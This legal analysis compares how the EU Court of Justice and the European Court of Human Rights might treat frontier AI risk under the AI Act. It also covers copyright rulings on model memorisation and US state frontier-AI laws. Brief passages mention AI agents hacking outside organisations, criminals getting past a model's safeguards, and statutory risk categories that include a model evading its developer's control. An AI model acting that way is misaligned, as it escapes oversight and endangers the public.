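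The ECtHR could still decide the same point in a case about a national fine. The GDPR requires companies to notify the authorities of data breaches, and a national authority might use a company's notification to fine it. German law prohibits using the notification in fine proceedings without the company's consent, which suggests that EU law leaves states a choice and that the ECtHR could review the fine fully. If the ECtHR held that companies have the protection Saunders had, Article 52(3) of the EU Charter would require the CJEU to give companies, including developers fined under the AI Act, at least as much protection.

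## How much risk reduction each legal order demands

A Commission fine for inadequate mitigation would also raise the question of how much risk a developer may leave in place. Neither the AI Act nor the ECHR gives a figure. Seminara (2016) points out that the ECHR regulates risk through the right to life (Article 2) and the right to respect for private and family life (Article 8), although people usually think of European risk regulation as internal-market law.

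In the CJEU's health and safety cases, a company or government often argues that an authority was too cautious, whereas victims at the ECtHR tend to argue that a state was not cautious enough.

### Which risks a developer must look for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The word "possible" sets a low threshold, but the definition of systemic risk raises it by requiring the harm to be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", unless a model's reach alone gives it a significant impact on the EU market. A court could reconcile the two by requiring developers to search widely for risks but mitigate only those that a well-informed developer could foresee.

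What a developer can foresee depends partly on its testing. Article 55 also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so a developer could hardly claim not to have known of a danger that such tests would have revealed. Crime and a model's own behaviour can both be foreseeable. After the 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, no developer could convincingly call loss of control unforeseeable.

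The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Each year, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people and a 1-in-2 chance of an attack that kills two both mean one expected death. The definition does not settle whether a developer may treat these risks alike. The CJEU would probably expect more precautions against the first, because the Act defines systemic risks as those that can spread at scale.

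### Precaution in EU law

Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions can act against a serious risk before anyone has proved it. In 1996, the Commission banned exports of British beef because mad cow disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The CJEU upheld the ban in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), holding that the institutions did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent.

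*Pfizer* (2002) shows the limits of the precautionary principle. The Council of the European Union had banned an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The General Court, as it is now called, still upheld the ban. It held that precaution requires a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and that the institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or insist on zero risk.

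A precautionary measure must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. In *Pfizer*, the court left the institutions considerable discretion on this because the science was complex. The Commission could therefore probably restrict a model after credible tests showed that it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, even if nobody had yet used it to do so. A restriction based on general fears about powerful AI would be much harder to defend.

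In *Blaise* (2019), French activists on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide rules were too weak, partly because manufacturers supply their own safety tests. The CJEU upheld the rules, but said authorities must also consider other evidence and may not automatically give the manufacturer's studies more weight. The same approach would suit frontier models, whose developers do most of their own testing.

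Pesticide manufacturers, however, need approval before they can sell a product and must show that it is safe. The AI Act requires no such approval for models, so the Commission would have to prove an infringement before imposing a fine.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires measures that reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. Article 55 does not mention acceptable risk. In practice, developers are the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and those that have signed the code of practice set their own acceptance criteria.

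The Commission can request further mitigation from the developer under Article 93 if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The EU courts can review the Commission's decision, but *Pfizer* suggests that they would not choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. If the Commission does nothing, the developer's own criteria will usually stand.

In *Pfizer*, the court let the EU's institutions decide how much risk is acceptable on democratic grounds, because they have a political responsibility that scientists lack. That reason is weaker for Article 55. Ministers in the Council had banned the antibiotic themselves, whereas the EU's legislature has left developers and the AI Office to decide how much risk from frontier models is acceptable.

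The missing threshold could also help a developer that faces a fine. EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties, and the developer could argue that nobody had told it what level of risk was too high. The Commission would have a stronger case if it had first requested specific measures and the developer had ignored them.

### What the ECHR requires of states

Under the ECHR, states have positive obligations to protect people from private parties and from some natural dangers. Stoyanova's *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* analyses these obligations in terms of what the state knew, whether its failure to act contributed to the harm, and what it could reasonably have done.

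*Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) was about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) about an explosion at a rubbish tip, *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) about climate change, and *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025) about toxic waste. The court adapted its test to each danger:

| Case | Knowledge | Causation | Adequate measures | Margin of appreciation |
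|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Osman* | The police knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to identified people | Action might have been expected to avoid the risk | Reasonable steps within police powers | Police may set priorities and must respect suspects' rights |
| *Öneryıldız* | Officials knew or should have known of the danger to people living nearby | A gas-extraction system could have been effective | Regulation, supervision and practical safety measures | Wide, but the state must use the powers it has |
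| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | States know the scientific evidence | Action had a real prospect of reducing the harm | Binding targets and timely action | Narrow on aims, wide on means |
| *Cannavacciuolo* | Authorities had long known of the general risk | No need to prove what caused each illness | Risk assessment, clean-up, enforcement and public information | Wide on means, but the court checks diligence and speed |

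In *Osman*, the teacher, Paget-Lewis, shot the pupil's father dead and wounded the boy. The Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom* quotes the test, which requires authorities to take the "measures within the scope of their powers" that they reasonably could. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. A psychiatrist had interviewed Paget-Lewis three times without finding signs of mental illness, no evidence linked him to the vandalism at the family's home, and his vague threats did not clearly refer to the family.

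A state can violate the ECHR without knowing of a risk. Stoyanova (2020) argues in *Fault, Knowledge and Risk within the Framework of Positive Obligations* that deciding what a state "ought to have known" involves normative judgments as well as facts. The ECtHR could therefore expect a state with a specialised AI safety institute to notice more than the London police did in 1987.

The authorities in *Öneryıldız* had much clearer warning. In May 1991, experts reported that a municipal tip beside an Istanbul slum had no protection against a methane explosion. The city council opposed recommendations to make the site safe. Nearly two years later, the tip exploded and buried several homes, killing 39 people. Turkey argued that the applicant, who lost nine relatives, had built his house there illegally, but the European Court of Human Rights noted that the authorities had tolerated the settlement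 for years.

The judgment also requires states to regulate the licensing, setup, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. The rules must require those responsible to take practical safety measures and must include procedures for finding mistakes. The ECtHR has applied such duties to waste sites, nuclear tests and a reservoir. It has not yet decided whether developing or releasing a frontier model counts as a dangerous activity.

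### Harm with many causes

On causation, *KlimaSeniorinnen* and *Cannavacciuolo* are closer precedents for frontier AI than *Öneryıldız*. The danger in *Öneryıldız* came from a rubbish tip, which is easy to locate, whereas the harm from a frontier model may depend on its developer, its users and weaknesses in other companies' software.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was doing too little against climate change. Switzerland replied that its emissions were a tiny part of the world's total. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot evade its responsibility by pointing to other states. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", and the association did not have to show that the harm would have been avoided "but for" the state's failure. Stoyanova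 (2024) explains that causation still matters because positive obligations rest on the idea that people would have been better protected if the state had acted.

According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the ECtHR concluded that Switzerland had not acted "in time and in an appropriate way". The court gave states little discretion over whether to pursue ambitious climate targets, partly because they had already accepted such targets in international agreements. No comparable agreement sets a maximum acceptable risk from AI, so the court would probably leave states more discretion over aims as well as means.

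Reich's *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies* reads the judgment as requiring proper procedure. On that reading, the ECtHR could ask whether a state had assessed AI risks and followed its own plan, without the court deciding what probability of disaster is acceptable.

In *Cannavacciuolo*, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades in an area near Naples. Parliamentary investigators reported rising cancer rates in 1996, but the authorities did not start identifying polluted farmland systematically until 2013. Italy argued that nobody had proved the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The European Court of Human Rights replied that scientific uncertainty did not remove Italy's duty to protect the applicants. Investigating the risk was a central part of that duty, so Italy could not use its failure to investigate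 as a defence.

This reasoning brings the ECtHR close to the CJEU's approach to precaution. Both courts accept action before scientists are certain and expect a proper risk assessment. But in *Pfizer*, precaution allowed the EU to act, whereas in *Cannavacciuolo* it helped to establish that Italy had to act. The ECtHR gave Italy two years from when the judgment became final to carry out general measures, according to the court's *Key Cases 2025* (2025).

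States can still decide when to make some assessments. Norway had licensed oil exploration in the Barents Sea, and its Supreme Court had accepted that the authorities could postpone the environmental assessment until companies submitted plans for production. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *Greenpeace Nordic v Norway* (October 2025), according to its *Overview of the Case-law 2025* (2026). Postponing an assessment in this way would be harder to defend for a model with openly released weights, because nobody can reliably withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

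People who merely fear a future AI disaster will find it difficult to complain to the ECtHR. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the individual women failed because climate change had not affected them severely enough, and only their association could proceed. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the court rejected all the associations' complaints. The ECtHR will therefore probably examine a state's AI precautions only after somebody has suffered harm, while the CJEU can review the Commission's precautions beforehand.

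### Results and reasonable effort

A state does not breach the ECHR merely because it failed to prevent a foreseeable harm. Stoyanova notes that the measures needed to prevent it might have conflicted with other important interests. For example, a state could reduce cybercrime by reading everyone's conversations with chatbots, but this would severely invade their privacy.

The AI Convention's explanatory report makes this less clear by describing the general duty to protect human rights in Article 4 as an obligation of result rather than one of means. The required result cannot be the prevention of all harm, for the same reason. If the required result is only that states regulate AI, Stoyanova argues, calling the duty an obligation of result adds little, because states still choose how strictly to regulate. She infers that the drafters were uncertain or could not agree about how demanding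 the duty should be.

On a more modest reading, the required result might be only that states comply with their existing human rights obligations, most of which call for reasonable efforts when private parties cause the harm. The CJEU would do well to adopt that reading if it used the Convention to interpret Article 55. Otherwise, it could require developers to prevent every serious harm, which is more than the ECtHR requires of states.

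### A city without heating

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model in January 2027 that can help moderately skilled attackers exploit flaws in the controllers of heating networks. The developer tests the model properly, adds safeguards that block most dangerous requests and documents the remaining risk. The Commission examines the model and raises no objection. Assume the developer has fully complied with the AI Act.

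The developer also warns a national cybersecurity agency that local heating companies use controllers with a known flaw. The agency has the power to order repairs but does nothing. In late November, criminals get around the model's safeguards and use it to shut down the heating in a northern city of 300,000 people. The outage lasts five days at temperatures around −10°C, and 40 people die.

The victims' relatives could have a strong case against the state even though the developer complied with its duties. Like the experts' report in *Öneryıldız*, the developer's warning identified the danger and where it existed. The agency had ten months to act and the necessary powers. Repairs would have had a real prospect of preventing the deaths or reducing their number, so the relatives would not need to prove that repairs would have made the attack fail.

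The state's best argument would be that the risk was not immediate. The attack depended on a decision by unknown criminals, and *Osman* shows that the ECtHR makes allowances for unpredictable human behaviour. The relatives would reply that the flaw exposed the whole city every day, and that the ECtHR accepted a continuing danger to residents as imminent in *Cannavacciuolo*. The ECtHR would probably find their argument more convincing if the agency knew of earlier attacks on similar networks. One general warning among thousands would be much weaker evidence.

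The developer's compliance would show that its safeguards were reasonable, but would not explain why the agency did nothing. The relatives might also find it easier to win against the state than against the developer. To get damages from the developer under EU product liability law, they would have to show that a defect in the model caused the deaths. In *N.W. v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), about a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a vaccination, the CJEU allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence. A developer that had followed the AI Act could still argue that the model was not defective.

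### The Commission's exclusive powers as a defence

The Commission's exclusive powers would protect the state against the complaint that the model's safeguards were too weak, because *Osman* limits the duty to measures within the authorities' powers, but they would not excuse the agency's failure to have the controllers repaired. EU cybersecurity legislation generally sets minimum standards for such companies, so the state could also have imposed stricter ones.

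The state also had some influence over the model. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need it to do so for their own tasks under the AI Act. If the agency had given such an authority evidence that the model's safeguards were failing, a request to the Commission could itself have been a reasonable measure. The relatives would then have to show that the request had a real prospect of reducing the harm, which would be difficult if the Commission already knew as much as the agency did.

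The principle from *KlimaSeniorinnen* that a state cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to other states does not transfer perfectly. Switzerland could reduce its own emissions whatever other countries did, but a member state cannot exercise the Commission's powers under Article 88. The principle applies much better to the heating network, where the state and the Commission each controlled a different part of the risk.

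### The delay to the high-risk rules

Suppose also that the heating company had bought an AI system in spring 2027 to keep the network's pressure safe, and that the attackers fooled it with false sensor readings. The AI Act lists safety components for heating supply as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to resist such attacks. That requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, a few days after the attack in this example.

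The provider could therefore have complied with the AI Act even though the system lacked protection that the Act would soon require. Postponing the Act's requirements would not suspend the state's duties under the ECHR. In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy had planned a regulation on polluted farmland since 2006 but adopted it only in 2019, and the ECtHR counted the delay against it. That case differs because Italy was responsible for its own delay, whereas the EU's legislature postponed the AI Act's requirements.

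Much would depend on what the state could have done in the meantime. It could have required heating companies to keep manual controls, inspect their sensors and maintain emergency shelters. Its power to set requirements for AI systems is less certain. According to Recital 1 of the Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. If the CJEU applied this restriction even before the high-risk requirements took effect, a state would have to manage the risk through general safety and cybersecurity law.

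The model's developer could not use the postponement to justify weak safeguards, because it did not affect the frontier duties.

### When the duties would become incompatible

If the ECtHR found a violation because the agency had not ordered repairs, the courts would differ only in strictness. The state could comply with both legal orders by supervising heating companies more closely. The developer might face more questions from national authorities, but its duties under Article 55 would stay the same.

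Public warnings could cause more friction. *Öneryıldız* and *Cannavacciuolo* require states to give people information about serious risks, while Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they receive under it. But a state could usually tell residents to prepare for a heating failure without revealing the developer's trade secrets or explaining how to attack a controller.

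The duties would become incompatible if only a restriction on the model could protect people. Suppose the model found a previously unknown flaw that no company could repair in time, and the Commission refused to act. The ECtHR might hold that the state should have blocked access to the model, while the CJEU might hold that only the Commission could restrict it.

The CJEU has limited states' precautionary measures before. In *Fidenato* (2017), Italy had banned a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised, and prosecuted farmers who planted it. The CJEU held that a state could take emergency measures under the EU's rules on genetically modified food only if the product was evidently likely to pose a serious risk, and that the precautionary principle alone was not enough. Under the AI Act, the EU does not authorise models before release, but states also have no comparable emergency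 power to restrict them. States might rely on national security instead, although the CJEU does not exempt a measure from EU law merely because a government invokes national security.

As with a national ban on companion chatbots, such a conflict is unlikely unless the danger is immediate and blocking the model is clearly the only effective measure.

A preliminary reference could settle whether, under EU law, the Commission's exclusive powers prevent a state from acting in an emergency to protect life. If a state temporarily blocked a frontier model and the developer challenged the decision, the national court could refer that question to the CJEU. If the CJEU allowed a temporary block until the Commission had decided, the state could meet its obligations under both legal orders. If it did not, the ECtHR would have to decide whether the state had violated the right to life by obeying EU law.

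## Shared and parallel AI rules under other pairs of courts

The CJEU and the ECtHR interpret different texts, so a disagreement between them could come from the wording, from the judges or from the lack of a court above them. Other pairs of courts help separate these causes. Some share a text, some have to follow another court's rulings, and some answer to the same supreme court.

### A trade mark rule with two readings

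The EFTA Court interprets the law of the European Economic Area (EEA) for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Most of that law is EU legislation that the three states have agreed to apply, so the court often interprets the same words as the CJEU. National judges can ask it for an advisory opinion, which does not formally bind them. The EFTA Surveillance Authority supervises the three states much as the Commission supervises EU members, and it can bring cases against them before the court.

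The two courts' best-known disagreement was about imports. A trade mark owner normally cannot stop people from reselling goods it has sold, because the sale "exhausts" its rights. Article 7(1) of a 1988 EU directive applied this rule to goods the owner had put on the market within the EEA, but did not mention goods it had sold elsewhere.

In *Maglite* (1997), a company imported American torches into Norway without the maker's consent. The EFTA Court advised that each EFTA state could decide whether a sale outside the EEA also ended the trade mark owner's right to control resale (international exhaustion). It relied partly on the EEA's aims being more limited than the EU's. The EU is a customs union with a common trade policy, whereas the EFTA states control their own trade with the rest of the world.

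The CJEU read the same article differently in *Silhouette* (1998). An Austrian spectacle maker had sold 21,000 out-of-fashion frames for resale in Bulgaria or the former Soviet Union, and a discount chain brought them back to Austria. The CJEU held that member states could not adopt international exhaustion, because goods would not move freely if their resale was lawful in one state and an infringement in another.

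In October 2007, a Norwegian court asked the EFTA Court about American hair products that importers were selling in Norway without L'Oréal's consent. According to MARQUES, an association of trade mark owners, the importers relied on *Maglite*. The Government of Iceland also argued that the EFTA states should be free to choose, given the different nature of the EEA. But in *L'Oréal* (July 2008), the EFTA Court abandoned its earlier position and held that the directive "precludes the unilateral introduction or maintenance of international exhaustion" (quoted in Cosmetics Business, *L'Oréal wins parallel trading case at EFTA court*).

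The EFTA Court changed its mind mainly because of its duty to keep EEA law in line with EU law. Neither the text nor the EEA's aims had changed in the meantime. The EEA Agreement requires the court to follow relevant CJEU rulings from before May 1992, when the parties signed the agreement, and a separate treaty requires it to take "due account" of later ones. The CJEU has no such duty towards the EFTA Court. The CJEU had also not ruled on the point when the EFTA Court decided *Maglite*.

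Even with this duty, the disagreement lasted almost ten years after *Silhouette*, because the EFTA Court could not correct itself until a suitable case arrived. The practical damage was limited because the courts differed only in strictness. *Maglite* permitted international exhaustion but did not require it, and an importer who obtained the owner's consent complied with both readings.

The EFTA Court can also influence the EU courts. In 2001, it ruled against Norway for banning cornflakes with added vitamins and iron, and said that a purely hypothetical risk could not justify such a ban. The EU's General Court cited that judgment in *Pfizer* when it set the same limit on the precautionary principle.

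Courts with a duty to keep the law aligned may sometimes read the same text differently. In *O. and B.* (2014), the CJEU held that an EU directive did not give residence rights to the foreign spouse of someone returning to their own country, but that the EU treaty provision on citizenship could. The EEA has no such citizenship, so in *Jabbi* (2016), about a Gambian man whose Norwegian wife had returned from Spain, the EFTA Court found the right in the directive itself, which gave families much the same protection.

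### The AI Act in the EFTA states

EU legislation on the internal market becomes part of the EEA Agreement through decisions of the EEA Joint Committee, as the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains. The EU marked the AI Act as relevant to the EEA, but the Act does not apply in the three EFTA states without such a decision. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 legal acts awaiting incorporation in April 2026. Norway's government published a draft AI law for consultation in June 2025 and hoped to have it in force by late summer 2026. A Norwegian developer that sells in the EU has to comply with the Act there in any case.

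Incorporation also raises the question of who would take on the Commission's exclusive role in supervising frontier developers. In other fields, the EFTA states have often given the Commission's tasks to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, whose decisions companies can challenge at the EFTA Court. If they did the same here, two authorities could assess the same model, and two courts could interpret "systemic risk" in the same text. The EFTA Court would probably follow a CJEU ruling on the term, but if its own case came first, it would have to interpret the term without one, as in *Maglite*.

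### Whether a trained model contains a copy

English and German courts both used to have to follow the CJEU on copyright. The United Kingdom kept most of its EU-derived copyright law when it left the EU, but CJEU rulings from 2021 onwards do not bind its courts. A week apart in November 2025, an English judge and a Munich court considered whether an AI model contains a copy of the works it was trained on.

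A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They mostly capture general patterns, but a model can also memorise parts of its training data well enough to reproduce them. An EU directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", but EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out.

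In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Getty still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that this argument depended on whether Stability would have infringed copyright by making the model's weights in the UK.

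The judge rejected the claim. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes her finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had more success against OpenAI. It showed that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics almost word for word without internet access, so the lyrics had to come from the model's parameters (mainly its weights). According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court treated this memorisation as a reproduction and held that the text and data mining exception did not cover it. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) notes that the exception can still cover training that does not lead to memorisation.

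The German and UK rulings are weaker evidence of divergence than Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* suggests. The article presents them as a disagreement and predicts that an international consensus will take years, but both courts could have decided as they did even if they had agreed on the meaning of "reproduction". The Munich court had proof that the model could reproduce particular lyrics, whereas Getty did not base its claim about the weights on memorised photographs. The English judge also had to interpret a British rule on imported copies that the German court did not apply.

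Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, suggest a way to reconcile such cases, although they write about American law. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy only if somebody can extract the work in a straightforward way. That test would distinguish lyrics that a model reproduces on request from photographs that nobody has managed to retrieve.

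### A stricter ruling in Munich

The same Munich chamber went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, which Conventus Law describes. GEMA gave Suno the lyrics, a style and the title of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno produced recognisable melodies, although the prompts contained none. Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA was claiming only six works, and compared the model to a compressed music file, which loses detail but still contains the song.

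GEMA had to repeat identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. If a prompt produced the song once in 176 attempts on average, a user who tried ten times would have about a 5.5% chance of getting it. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, that might not be straightforward extraction. The Munich court considered one matching output per work enough, because repeating a prompt does not steer the model towards a particular result.

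Two parts of the judgment matter to frontier developers. The court said that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. It also rejected Suno's reliance on compliance with the AI Act, holding that the Act's copyright duties do not replace copyright law.

The court also interpreted American copyright law, because Suno had trained its models in the United States, and it rejected the fair use defence. Two Californian rulings from 2025 had favoured AI developers, but the court distinguished them because the training material in those cases had not reappeared in the outputs. American courts do not have to accept this reading of their law, and it is uncertain whether they would enforce the judgment.

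Critics dispute the chamber's view of memorisation. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the chamber stretched the meaning of reproduction in its OpenAI judgment by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as enough. Okoń examines in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. Their objection is stronger against the Suno judgment, where some songs took many attempts to extract, than against the OpenAI judgment, where ChatGPT repeated lyrics almost exactly.

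### Appeals and the first CJEU case on generative AI

None of these rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Suno can appeal. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge said the issue could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it does not contain an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gives the week of 9 November 2026 for the Court of Appeal hearing.

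The CJEU could settle the question for EU law, but it may not do so in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). Szpunar discusses the trained model only when addressing questions he considers hypothetical, and says some of his views there are provisional. He advises the judges to focus on the chatbot's answers instead.

On those answers, he proposes to protect how a publisher expresses the news but not the facts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he would ask whether the chatbot obtained an article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

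The publisher's only example would probably fail that test. Its article reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary added a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the project, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, 2026). The judges have begun to deliberate, and Mondaq did not expect a judgment before 2027 (*First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright*, 2025).

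If the CJEU does not address the trained model, another German case could bring the question back. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has a pending dispute about text and data mining that involves LAION, an organisation that compiles training data. The Munich chamber saw no need to consult the CJEU about Suno, but the Federal Court of Justice, as a court of last resort, is less free to decide the question without the CJEU.

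A CJEU ruling would not bind the English courts, but they might follow it. In *TuneIn* (2021), about an app that gave British users access to foreign radio stations, the Court of Appeal could have departed from the CJEU's older copyright case law but chose not to. Until the courts align, a company's model could be lawful in London and infringe copyright in Munich. The company could satisfy both courts by obtaining licences or removing memorised works, so the difference is again one of strictness, although meeting the stricter standard would be expensive.

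### Frontier laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

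- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature first set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law, including its lower threshold. Both definitions are much narrower than the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights. A model that helped employers discriminate against thousands of applicants could pose a systemic risk under EU law but not a catastrophic risk under California's.

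California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors.

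These are differences in strictness. If a developer discovers an incident on Monday 1 March 2027, a report by Thursday would meet both the New York deadline and California's ordinary one. An audit for Illinois would not breach any duty in the other two states.

### Who has the last word on a state law

The statutes could still come to mean different things, because the California Supreme Court, the Illinois Supreme Court and the New York Court of Appeals each have the last word on their own state's statute. None of them has to follow the others, and the US Supreme Court cannot impose a common interpretation. It has declined to review state courts' readings of state law since *Murdock v Memphis* (1875).

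In *Cothron v White Castle* (2023), a restaurant manager complained that her employer had scanned her fingerprints for years without the consent that an Illinois biometrics law required. A federal appeals court was unsure whether the company had broken the law once or with every scan, so it asked the Illinois Supreme Court, much as a national court in Europe would make a preliminary reference. The Illinois court ruled, by four votes to three, that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion. The federal court had to accept the answer, and the state legislature changed the law the following year.

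Courts can also interpret identical wording differently. Nearly all states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which requires judges to apply it in a way that makes the law uniform. The Act replaces other state law on the theft of trade secrets. In 2006, the highest courts of Wisconsin and New Hampshire both had to decide whether it also replaces state law on confidential information that is not valuable or secret enough to be a trade secret. The Wisconsin court allowed companies to sue over such information under other state law, and the New Hampshire court did not.

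The frontier laws leave similar room for courts to disagree. A court in New York might treat ten cyberattacks with the same model as a single incident, while a court in California might count ten. If each attack caused $200 million in damage, the total would pass the $1 billion threshold in New York, but no single attack would do so in California. When a legislature copies another state's law, American courts often presume that it also adopts the interpretation given by that state's courts. That presumption offers little help here, because New York borrowed California's wording before the California courts had settled what it meant.

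A developer could handle most such differences by following the broader reading everywhere. Conflicting duties are unlikely as long as the laws mainly require plans, reports and audits. Duties would conflict if, for example, one state required developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret.

The US Supreme Court decides whether federal law overrides a state statute (preemption) and whether the statute violates the US Constitution. A ruling on either point could affect all three laws. Developers might argue, for example, that the duty to publish safety frameworks unconstitutionally forces them to speak. In *X Corp. v Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content such as hate speech.

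The objection that California is regulating the whole country would probably be weaker. In *National Pork Producers v Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, even though most producers were in other states. SB 53 also lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting requirement, if there is one.

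### Two rulings on the Pentagon and Anthropic

Two federal rulings from 2026 show what a common superior court could change. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

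In August, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

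The courts took very different views of the same dispute. The California court was concerned with punishment for speech, and the appeals court with a supplier's power over its product. The rulings do not directly contradict each other, though, because a designation under one statute could be lawful even if a designation under another was retaliation.

Both cases raise questions of federal law, so the US Supreme Court could settle them for the whole country. But it chooses which cases to hear, and in recent years it has heard about 60 a year out of several thousand requests. Congress could also amend the statutes.

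No higher court can choose between conflicting judgments of the CJEU and the ECtHR. Suppose the CJEU upheld an EU law that barred developers from public contracts if they restrict how governments use their models, and a member state applied the law. If the ECtHR held that this violated a developer's freedom of expression, the member states would have to amend the law through the EU's institutions.

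### Conditions that went with agreement

Judges in *Maglite* and in the trade secrets cases disagreed despite working from a shared text, but that text narrowed their dispute to a particular sentence rather than the purpose of the law. The English and German copyright rulings started from related texts, but different evidence and a separate British rule make it impossible to tell how much the judges really disagreed.

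A duty to follow the other court has the best record. It is the main difference between the EFTA Court, which gave up its own reading, and the state courts, which had only a general instruction to promote uniformity. *TuneIn* shows that a court may follow another without such a duty, but agreement then depends on each new panel of judges. A common superior court can act faster and bind everyone if the question falls within its powers and it agrees to hear the case. Anthropic's dispute falls within the US Supreme Court's powers, but the meaning of SB 53 does not.

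These examples cannot show how much each condition contributes, because there are few of them and the courts differ in several ways at once. The EFTA Court's duty probably comes closest to the CJEU's position under Article 52(3) of the EU Charter. But that duty covers all the market rules the two courts share, whereas Article 52(3) applies only to rights that the ECHR also contains.
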